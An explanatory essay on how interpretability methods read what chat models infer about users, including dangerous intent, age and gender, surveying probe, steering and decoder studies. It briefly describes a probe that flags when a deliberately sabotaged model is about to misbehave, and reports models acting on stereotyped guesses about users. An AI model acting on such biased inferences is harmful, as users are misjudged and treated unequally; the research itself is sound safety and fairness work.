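# What it means for a language model to internally recognize that a user is dangerous

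## What would count as recognizing a dangerous user

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and a chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model trained further to hold a conversation. While producing a reply, a chat model also builds up information about the user, such as their likely age, mood and goals. Researchers can read some of this information from the numbers inside the model. Some users are dangerous, either to others (a man planning to attack a former colleague) or to themselves (a teenager planning suicide). Companies have begun to use internal readings to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such work on requests for help with cyberattacks, which contributed to detectors that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

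If such a reading goes up while a stalker is typing, it may mean that the model has recognized a stalker. But it might equally reflect a few telltale words, the subject of the conversation, or something that has no effect on the reply. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the readings are produced.

### From text to activations, and from activations to a score

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model produces text. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network reworks each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's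 list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a whole reply, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The lists of numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the process as a running total:

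activation at this layer = activation at the layer below + attention output + network output

An activation in a real model has thousands of numbers. Reading them one at a time reveals little, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the end of the user's message is a good place to look for any information the model has accumulated about the user so far.

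A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes of this sort for image models and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. To build one for danger, a researcher collects conversations with the labels "dangerous" and "harmless", runs the model on them, saves the activations and fits the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe, the simplest and commonest kind, computes

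score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and fitting a probe for "this user means harm" gave w = (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and b = 0.5. For a message with activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding the results gives 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. Adding b gives 1.0, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.73. For a second message with h = (−0.5, 1.0, 1.0), the sum is −2.0, adding b gives −1.5, and the score is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor would flag only the first message. In practice a message has many tokens, and the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues compare averages w·h over all of them before applying the sigmoid.

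Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behavior changes. In the toy case, adding half of w to the second message's activation gives (0, 1.25, 0), and the probe's score rises from 0.18 to 0.75. That rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model now answers differently, for example by refusing.

Probes return a number for a question that somebody fixed beforehand. Decoders are more flexible: they are language models that researchers train to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary words. For one such method, LatentQA, the training data pair an activation with a question and its answer. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the target model might read an instruction to reply with "triumphant hubris", and the decoder learns to report, from the activation alone, that the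 assistant's replies will convey self-assured victory. One could ask a decoder in the same way what the user wants. (Yet another approach looks for revealed beliefs, meaning what a model's answers to follow-up questions show it assumes about the user.)

Four measures describe how well these detectors perform. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

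Unlike the other measures, precision depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous users are in the whole population. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous users in a million, along with 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is under 1%, even though its sensitivity is high and its false-positive rate is low.

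### Four things a detector might detect

"Dangerous" can describe a subject, a request, an intention or a future act.

- A harmful topic: a student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The subject is grim and the question is ordinary coursework.
- A harmful request: somebody asks for a program that locks a hospital's files until it pays. A good answer would do damage in the wrong hands, whoever asked for it and why.
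- A user with harmful intent: a man asks for help in finding a woman's new address, having written earlier that she will be sorry she left. From an old friend with a wedding invitation to send, the same request would be innocent.
- A person who will do harm: somebody goes on to attack a colleague, having asked the chat model about nothing more than train times.

Each of these can occur without the others. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble the common and valuable questions that defenders of computer systems ask. A probe that responds to the topic would flag both groups. Intent doesn't always predict later conduct either, since people write down revenge fantasies that they never act on. A user can also be a danger to themselves while making a harmless request about a harmless topic. Someone who asks how to write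 a will may or may not be thinking of suicide.

The four also differ in what it takes to label an example correctly. Anyone can label a topic by reading the message, and a careful reader with a policy to consult can usually label a request. Labeling intent requires knowing what the writer had in mind. Labeling a person as someone who will do harm requires waiting to see whether they do.

### Four tests

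Even if a probe for dangerous users scores well on its test data, four more conditions must hold before we can conclude that the model recognizes danger: the activations must contain information that the wording alone doesn't reveal, that information must be about the user and not just the topic, the model must use it, and its estimate of the user must be correct.

Taken literally, the requirement about wording seems impossible to meet because, as Alain and Bengio point out, no layer of a network adds information that the input lacked. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that if Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. Layers instead put information into a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw code of the image file, which contains the same information,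 though a person relying on the code would not spot the lion in time.

So the probe's score has to be compared with that of a simple text classifier, such as one that only counts words or short strings of letters. The classifier's score is the text baseline. If the baseline is as high as the probe's score, the probe gives no reason to think that the model has worked anything out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues for this reason that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning. Garg went back to earlier experiments with probes that predict whether a statement is true. On statements comparing the sizes of numbers, a classifier that counted letters and words reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a good probe score there proves little. When Garg trained the same kind of classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49,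 no better than guessing, while the probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer.

A probe can also score well for a bad reason, by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a nonsense task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorizing the labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the nonsense task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2% respectively. The hidden layer added a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and a great deal of capacity to memorize, which is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear probes.

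Decoders have a similar problem, perhaps a worse one, because a decoder is itself a capable language model and may reconstruct the user's message from the activation, then answer from the message. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared decoders with a model that saw only the text, and the text-only model matched or beat them on tasks that asked about features of the input. Barez and colleagues call such failures severe and prevalent in existing decoders.

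A probe that beats the text baseline may still be detecting the topic rather than anything about the user. For example, it might pick up veiled talk of weapons that a word counter would miss. Separating user from topic requires an experiment that holds the topic constant. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) does this for a harmless kind of intent. Every message ends with someone sharing a thing they made, in words such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before that varies, and it shows whether the sender wants appreciation or criticism. The probe uses the activation just before the reply begins and is tested on phrasings that were not in its training data. Counting words scored 0.48, no better than chance, while the probe on a small Qwen model scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24.

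The birdhouse is the same in both versions, so the topic cannot explain the result. Because the probe might only be detecting a blunt instruction, Kwon also ran a variant in which both kinds of sender gave one. The probe still reached 0.90 to 1.00 across four models, against 0.69 for word counts. The results were less clear when Kwon checked whether the probe was tracking warmth of tone. A probe trained on warm messages scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on neutral ones, depending on the model. Even so, this is decent evidence that activations can carry information about what a sender wants, beyond the topic of the message.

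However, nobody in Kwon's messages means any harm, and collections of dangerous conversations are rarely so well matched. If most of the dangerous users in a training set write about weapons and most of the harmless ones write about recipes, a probe can score well by distinguishing weapons from recipes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem from their earlier work, in which they tested another team's probes for truth. The probes had been highly accurate on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the added ones.

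A model's activations may hold information about the user that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from those networks' activations. For one network design, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. But in a separate experiment with artificial strings of letters, the researchers placed the letter "c" at random, so that it was irrelevant to the task, and a probe could still detect its presence well above chance.

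To test whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to alter that information inside the model. Steering adds to the activation, while amnesic probing removes the part the probe reads by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This makes w·h zero for every text, so the probe can no longer tell texts apart. If the model's answers change, it was using the information or something removed along with it. Unchanged answers don't settle the question, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Results with these methods have been mixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) compares two studies of grammar, one of which concluded that probes can find features the model uses, and the other that removing a feature often causes little loss in performance even when the probe scores high.

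In Kwon's experiment, the small Qwen model's activations separated the two kinds of sender perfectly, but the model gave people who wanted appreciation what they wanted only 65% of the time. In the other replies, it offered feedback nobody had asked for. Steering raised the figure to 98%. Three of the six models Kwon tested had this problem, while the other three mostly respected the sender's wish without steering. The most obvious steering vector, the difference between the two groups' average activations at the layer where the probe read best, did not work. Kwon had to use the probe's own weights and search for a later layer. A probe can therefore read a distinction perfectly at one layer while changing the model's behavior requires steering at another. This gap between activations and behavior would be serious with a suicidal user, because the signal could be clear in the activations while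 the model cheerfully answered the literal question.

A model can also act on a wrong estimate, as when it mistakes a crime novelist for a poisoner and refuses to help. Whether an estimate is right about the person depends on facts outside the conversation, which most experiments can't access. Kwon's senders are invented, and their "intent" is a label attached to a template, so a perfect score means perfect agreement with the templates. The same applies to any experiment in which a researcher or another model writes the would-be attacker's lines. Real users may also lie about being security researchers or nurses, and a model that reads the message well will then get the person wrong. Even an accurate estimate of intent may not predict what the person does, because people change their minds.

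### Whether "recognize" is the right word

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether language models believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards an internal representation should meet before it is called a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer. It should be coherent, meaning that it is logically consistent and doesn't change when a sentence is rephrased. It should be uniform, meaning that the same method of reading it works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output. They treat all four standards as matters of degree, and compare a probe to a brain scan used to try to tell whether a person believes a claim.

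Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are for beliefs about whether sentences are true, but they also fit "this user means harm" fairly well. Accuracy and use correspond closely to the last two of the tests above. Coherence would require that a reading for "means harm" fall when a reading for "means well" rises, and that a threat get about the same reading in slang as in formal English. Uniformity would require one readout that works for fraud, stalking and self-harm, which may be unrealistic. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that even truth lies along somewhat different directions in the activations for positive and negative statements about cities, so a model could well have several narrow danger signals and no general one.

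Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict the next token could still know or recognize things. They say the common objection that it cannot, because it only predicts tokens, confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track who is writing because that helps it predict text. Their argument seems to show that recognition is possible, though it leaves open whether a given model has it.

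Two other objections are harder to answer. The first is that "recognize" implies being right, since nobody can recognize an innocent man as a murderer. Saying that a model recognized a dangerous user therefore implies that the user was dangerous, which studying the model's activations cannot establish. The second is that the category may come from the researcher rather than the model. A researcher has to choose a property before fitting a probe, and Belinkov warns that this choice can bias the conclusions. A probe for "dangerous user" will score every message it is given, including harmless ones, so its scores do not show that the model itself sorts people that way.

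The word "recognize" can be defended because ordinary recognition is also modest. A bartender who recognizes that a customer has had enough relies on a few signs, is sometimes wrong, and shows the recognition mainly by what they do next. If a model answers the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking, and steering the relevant activations switches the answer, then we can predict the model's behavior better by calling this recognition than by calling it a correlation. Herrmann and Levinstein apply the same standard to belief, which they would attribute to a model where doing so is useful. A more careful term for the state itself is "inferred intent", the model's internal estimate of whether the user means well or ill, since an estimate can be wrong.

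The dispute hardly matters for some purposes, such as safety filtering, which requires a reliable signal but no account of what the model does with it. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, although its builders had fitted it only on generic questions and answers about doing something dangerous. A filter can also work with a signal about topics or requests. But a company that wants to suspend an account or call the police is making a claim about a person, so it needs evidence that the signal concerns the user and is correct.

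## Reading age, gender, education and class: the 2024 dashboard study

A reading of a user's intentions is hard to check because only the user knows them. Age, gender, education and social class are easier to check because the user can say whether a reading is right. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard University published a study in which they aimed to read these four attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, and display them on a dashboard called TalkTuner. Much of the later work on user models starts from this study, and some of it disputes what it showed.

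Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the project to 2023, when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas was trying out ChatGPT's Portuguese and asked what she should wear to a fancy work event. The exchange led the lab she runs with Martin Wattenberg to spend two years building a system that shows what a chatbot assumes about its user. The lab aimed to make these assumptions visible, not to eliminate them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) quotes Wattenberg as saying that nobody expects another human to arrive as a blank slate, and that we should treat AI the same way.

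### How the probes and the dashboard worked

Chats rarely come labeled with the user's age or income, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write the conversations. The models played users from a given group, such as older adults, and that group became the conversation's label. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. Age has four classes, from child to older adult. Education has three levels, socioeconomic status is low, middle or high, and gender is male or female.

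The team originally included a non-binary class. Chen explains in *Demo of our TalkTuner system* that they removed it after finding problems in both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers, which confused non-binary gender identity with sexual orientation. This was an early hint that the data might reflect what a language model associates with a kind of person rather than how such people write.

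For each attribute, the team trained two linear probes. The reading probe takes the activation after an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and its accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98. The control probe takes the activation at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added, and its accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.96. The scores are close, but the difference between the probes matters because the added sentence is almost a direct question about the attribute. A good reading probe may therefore only show that the model can work out a user's age when prompted to. The control probe is closer to what the model has available just before it replies.

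Chen and colleagues used the control probes for steering. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández reused their implementation in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). They describe the steering vector as the probe's weights for the desired class, multiplied by a factor N and added at some of the layers.

The dashboard gave users access to both kinds of probe. It displayed the user model in real time beside the chat window and let the user change it. For example, someone the system had classified as a teenager could set the age to adult and see whether the answers improved.

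In a user study, participants liked seeing the system's internal state and felt more in control. The readings also helped them expose biased behavior. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite one bias from the study, in which the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it assumed were men than to users it assumed were women.

This is good evidence that people want such a dashboard, but much weaker evidence that the readings are accurate, since people can enjoy watching a gauge that is wrong. The users did at least know their own age and gender, so they could have noticed a bad reading. A monitor for harmful intent rarely gets that kind of correction, because a user who means harm has every reason to deny it. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the project also started a discussion about bias, privacy and whether AI developers should have to be more transparent. (What privacy law makes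 of such inferences is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

### What the wording alone predicts

The probes score well above chance, which is 0.25 for age and 0.50 for gender. In October 2026, Garg compared them with a more demanding baseline, in the same re-analysis of older probing studies that covered the probes for truth.

Garg's method places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from a deliberately simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the whole input. For a numerical target the definition is

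floor = 1 − (variation in the target that remains once the simple description is known) / (total variation in the target)

The ceiling has the same form, with the whole input in place of the simple description. The gap between them is the headroom, the only range in which a probe can show that the model has worked out something beyond the simple description. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

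U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe with U = 0 does no better than the simple description, and one with U = 1 recovers everything the input reveals. Garg uses an example from biology to show why the raw score isn't enough. Probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but they recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%. The raw scores differed more because a simple technical measure already reached 0.60 on the first dataset and only 0.13 on the second.

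There is no headroom between the floor and the ceiling if the simple description already reveals the answer, or if the input contains too little information for anyone to work it out. In either case, a probe's score, whether high or low, is not informative about the model.

A probe on conversations should at least outperform a classifier that uses only the text. Garg trained such classifiers, without a language model, on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. They used counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four letters, giving rarer ones more weight. A linear classifier worked best for every attribute and performed almost exactly as well as the probes.

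| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes fall within the statistical uncertainty of the text baseline, and all four control probes fall below its central estimate. For gender, with the ceiling set to 1, the formula gives U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. (Garg gets 0.27 from unrounded numbers.) The headroom is so small that a shift of one or two points in either score changes U drastically, so this result shouldn't be read as the model supplying a quarter of the answer. For education, U is negative. We should therefore do as Garg does for these attributes and rely on the direct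 comparison between probe and floor.

A classifier that saw only the user's turns did as well as one that saw the whole conversation, with scores between 0.91 and 0.98, so the clues to the user's traits are in what the role-played user writes, not in how the chatbot responds. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. The classifier had evidently learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 plays a woman or a teenager. Garg gives no scores for the activation probes on the same transfer. They would be very useful, since a real representation of the user ought to outperform word counts there.

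Some probes do better than spelling under this method. An earlier study claimed that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are in the world. For places worldwide, spelling alone predicts location with a score of 0.61, while the study's published probes scored 0.88 and 0.91, closing 70% to 77% of the gap between spelling and a perfect score. But for places in New York City, the probes did about as well as spelling or worse.

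Garg reports probe results for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which pieces flip between black and white. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 of a baseline that ignored flipping. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a baseline of 0.81. The model did track the board, but in different categories from the ones researchers first tried. A probe for "dangerous user" could fail for the same reason, even in a model that distinguishes users in some way that matters for safety.

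Garg's re-analysis shows that the dashboard study's probe accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 don't prove that Llama-2-Chat represents users' attributes, because a classifier without access to the model's activations is just as accurate. Garg says that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a user model, because the role-played users wrote their attributes into the text, and that a proper test would need conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

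The re-analysis also does not affect the steering results, because Garg's method does not test whether a model uses what a probe reads. If moving the activations in the "older adult" direction makes the chatbot answer as if to an older adult, then its replies depend on that direction, no matter how easily one could predict the label from word counts.

I think this leaves the case for a user model weaker than the headline accuracies suggested, but still alive.

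Steering is limited evidence because it shows what happens when researchers change the activations, not that the model changes them itself when it talks to an older user. The direction may also represent topics and vocabulary associated with older people in the training data, rather than the user's age.

A probe for dangerous users may have the same weakness if its training data come from a language model playing an attacker. A role-played attacker tends to make its intent explicit in the message, so a classifier that only counts words can detect it.

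### Stereotypes in place of statements

Neplenbroek and colleagues had raised a related complaint a year before Garg. They argue that the dashboard study's conversations convey the user's identity mostly through stereotypes introduced by the model that wrote the conversations, and that this makes it impossible to tell how much the reading of identity depends on stereotypes. To control for this, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user opens with either a neutral greeting or a statement about themselves, such as that they are 16 years old, and then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

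The probes learned only from the openings, with an extra "no information" class for openings that revealed nothing. They reached 100% accuracy on the openings in all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). We learn little from this accuracy, because the openings state the answer outright. The interesting result is how the probes behaved later in conversations where the user never stated an identity.

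In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not run a text baseline, but a word-count classifier trained on the openings could not have learned that miso soup is associated with "Asian". That association must come from the model's training, so this experiment avoids the main problem with the dashboard data.

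The readings also had some connection to the models' behavior. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases when asked directly about the user's race or gender. But after a stereotypically Asian conversation, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop when asked to write a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture". A company that tested its chatbot only by asking it about the user would have missed this.

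However, the readings were often wrong about the user, even when the user had said who they were. With Gemma, when white users mentioned interests stereotyped as belonging to another group, the probe's reading matched the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened with non-binary users. In Llama, gender stereotypes caused the probe to misread the user's gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. In neutral conversations, the readings for both Gemma and Llama also drifted toward "child".

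Steering partly fixed the problem. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the activations toward the group the user had stated, that group became the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The models also mentioned it more often in their replies. These results, from newer models and cleaner training data, support the dashboard study's claim that probe weights can change how a model treats a user. But as the steering strength N grew, the replies mentioned the group more and more until they contained nothing else, which suggests that part of the vector's effect is just to make the group's name more likely. Steering toward "no information", to stop the model from assuming any group, mostly failed, and the replies to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

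### Real people's conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of templates. They come from two collections whose participants reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 in English from 1,220 participants in India and the United States.

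The team first asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to guess each PRISM user's attributes from the conversation, with its reasoning mode switched off. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

They then compared Kimi with a majority baseline, which always guesses the most common group. Kimi beat the baseline on only two of seven attributes: gender (58.6 against 49.8) and whether the user was a native English speaker (70.4 against 58.9). On education, Kimi scored 33.0 against the baseline's 59.7. On the other four attributes, it scored between one and five points below the baseline, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

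Because a model's activations might contain information that its answers leave out, the team also trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes could not rely on recognizing individuals. In the later layers, the probes generally beat the baselines by a small margin. The best F1 scores were around 0.4 for classification among all the groups and about 0.7 for classification between two equally common groups, even though the team often picked contrasts that ought to be easy, such as people aged 18 to 24 against people over 55. These scores are far below the dashboard study's 0.94 to 0.98. The later work on inferred intent also found that probes trained on explicit cues can perform poorly on natural conversations.

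Scores may be low because the conversations don't reveal the attributes, so low scores don't prove that the models fail to infer what they could. It's hard to tell from a question about recipes whether the writer is married. Garg shows that a drop in raw scores can mislead, using small models trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, or best possible score, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom. Nobody has estimated a ceiling for PRISM, but a lack of information in the conversations may explain some of the low scores, since the best-predicted attribute was English proficiency, which shows in almost every sentence a person writes.

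To test whether users' demographics affect the answers, Neplenbroek and colleagues also appended questions about salaries, medical care, legal problems, benefits and politics to the real conversations and recorded how the advice changed. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

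The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did. Salary recommendations were higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after conversations about job hunting. Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,678 between two users from the same group who had discussed different topics, and by $1,681 between users who differed in both group and topic. The average difference was still $1,494 between users who shared both, so topic also left much of the variation unexplained.

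Different groups of people tend to talk about different topics. Younger participants discussed job searches more, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. When the team added topic to a statistical model of the advice, the influence of demographics shrank by about 14%. A system can therefore treat groups differently without inferring which group anyone belongs to. Similarly, a chatbot that becomes more cautious after a conversation about poisons may be responding to the topic rather than to the user.

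### Phrasing counts, a name does not

Differences in treatment can come from how people phrase a request as well as from its topic. Van Koevering and Field tested this in *It's How You Ask* (August 2026), using 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I". The other was the more direct style found more often in men's writing. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing.

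Requests in the style associated with women tended to get plainer, less formal responses, most consistently for emails and least for resignation letters. The models did more than copy the user's style, since the complexity of the request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the response.

Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a particular name, chosen from the most common men's and women's names in the 1990 US census. The name's gender did not significantly affect the complexity of the responses or their linguistic features, but phrasing had as large an effect as before.

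Probes on a small Llama model fitted this pattern. They distinguished the two styles with 0.988 accuracy at layer 5, but identified the gender of the name with only 0.717 accuracy. The name is therefore a plausible example of information that a probe can partly recover but the model doesn't use, at least for these tasks.

The accuracies deserve the same suspicion as those in the dashboard study. The two styles differ in words like "maybe", so a word counter should separate them easily, and one trained on the twenty names should get their gender right nearly every time. Van Koevering and Field also swapped activations between the two versions of a request, and the output changed most when they did this in the early layers. But the versions differ in wording throughout, so the swap replaces much more than style. Simply comparing the responses gives better evidence that models use phrasing.

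Even that comparison doesn't show whether gender plays any part in the effect. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender. A simpler explanation is that a request to write something "together" leads to a chattier reply, whoever sends it. Raters also found the rewrites in the style associated with women less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 on a five-point scale), so some of the effect may come from their awkwardness. A name in a sign-off is also a weak cue about the user, since people often draft letters for somebody else.

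## Reading open-ended beliefs about the user: Transluce's decoders

A linear probe answers one fixed question, and its training labels usually describe the user, or the user that a language model was playing. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research lab Transluce instead trained a decoder that takes questions about any attribute in ordinary language. They judged it mainly by whether it reports what the model assumes about the user, even when the assumption is false.

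In one of Transluce's examples, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has treated the user as French without saying so. A user who had mentioned Shibuya Crossing would get the rate for the yen.

### Drawing out a revealed belief

Asking a model directly what it assumes about the user often fails. In the template experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the models almost never named the group that their other answers catered to. Choi and colleagues instead ask a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" for nationality. If the reply sends the user to a renewal center in Tokyo, the model's revealed belief is that the user is Japanese.

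In practice, the model writes several replies, and a second language model acts as a judge. It reads each reply and chooses which value of the attribute the reply took for granted, with "none of the above" as an option. The judge answers several times with the options in different orders, and the results are averaged:

p(a) = average probability that the judge gives to value a, over all replies and all orderings

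The value with the highest p counts as the revealed belief.

### Training the decoder

To train a decoder, Choi and colleagues needed many examples with a known revealed belief. They listed 80 attributes, such as marital status and exercise habits, with 3 to 20 values each. For each value, they generated system prompts (instructions a chat model receives before the user's message) that state or hint at the value. For each attribute, they generated user messages that are hard to answer well without knowing the attribute. For example, a system prompt might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user might then ask how many calories to eat per day.

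The model may ignore such a clue, so they kept a pair of prompts only if the value in the system prompt had the highest p and this p was more than 0.01 above its level with an empty system prompt. In an invented example, a system prompt places the user in Japan and the model's two replies score 0.9 and 0.7 for Japan, so p is 0.8. If p is 0.02 with an empty system prompt, they would keep the pair. But if a system prompt places the user in the United States and p is 0.85 with or without it, they would drop the pair, because the model assumes by default that users are American. About 79,000 of 399,000 pairs passed for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

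The decoder follows the LatentQA design. It is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its input begins with a row of question marks, and the researchers replace the activations at those positions with activations saved from the original model. A question follows, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training adjusts the extra weights to make the decoder's answers match the revealed beliefs.

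The saved activations come only from the user's message. A question about calories doesn't reveal how often the user exercises, so the decoder can answer correctly only if the model carried that information forward from the system prompt. This is a better design than the dashboard study's conversations, where the user's own words revealed the answer. However, the decoder could still be reconstructing the system prompt and answering from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion.

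### Consistency and control

Choi and colleagues set two criteria for a good readout. Consistency requires that the decoder's answer match the revealed belief. Control requires that changing the activations to switch the decoder's answer from "female" to "male" also change the model's own replies, for example the clothes it recommends for a formal event. They concede that a decoder could meet both criteria without finding the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be a well-defined object, and they settle for predicting behavior.

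The decoder did well on consistency with synthetic data, even for attributes that were missing from its training. Real conversations, which Choi and colleagues took from the PRISM collection, were harder to test because most follow-up questions biased the result. When they asked Llama for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always female. They found usable questions only for gender, and only in the smaller model. These were requests for a made-up Wikipedia infobox and a made-up obituary, and they kept the conversations in which the two agreed on gender.

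The decoder matched the participants' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Belief and truth always agreed in the training data, but they sometimes differ in PRISM, and there the decoder follows the belief more closely than the truth.

A linear probe trained on the participants' true gender predicted the revealed belief less accurately than the decoder did. Choi and colleagues take this as a warning against the common practice of training probes on true labels to find out what a model believes. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the probe read only the last five tokens at one layer, while the decoder read the user's whole message. Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with probes and direct questions but not with a text-only classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 73% comes from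 the wording of the messages alone.

Direct questions worked much worse on the larger Llama. It gave the right gender 26% of the time in free-form answers and 6% in multiple choice, while its decoder reached 47%.

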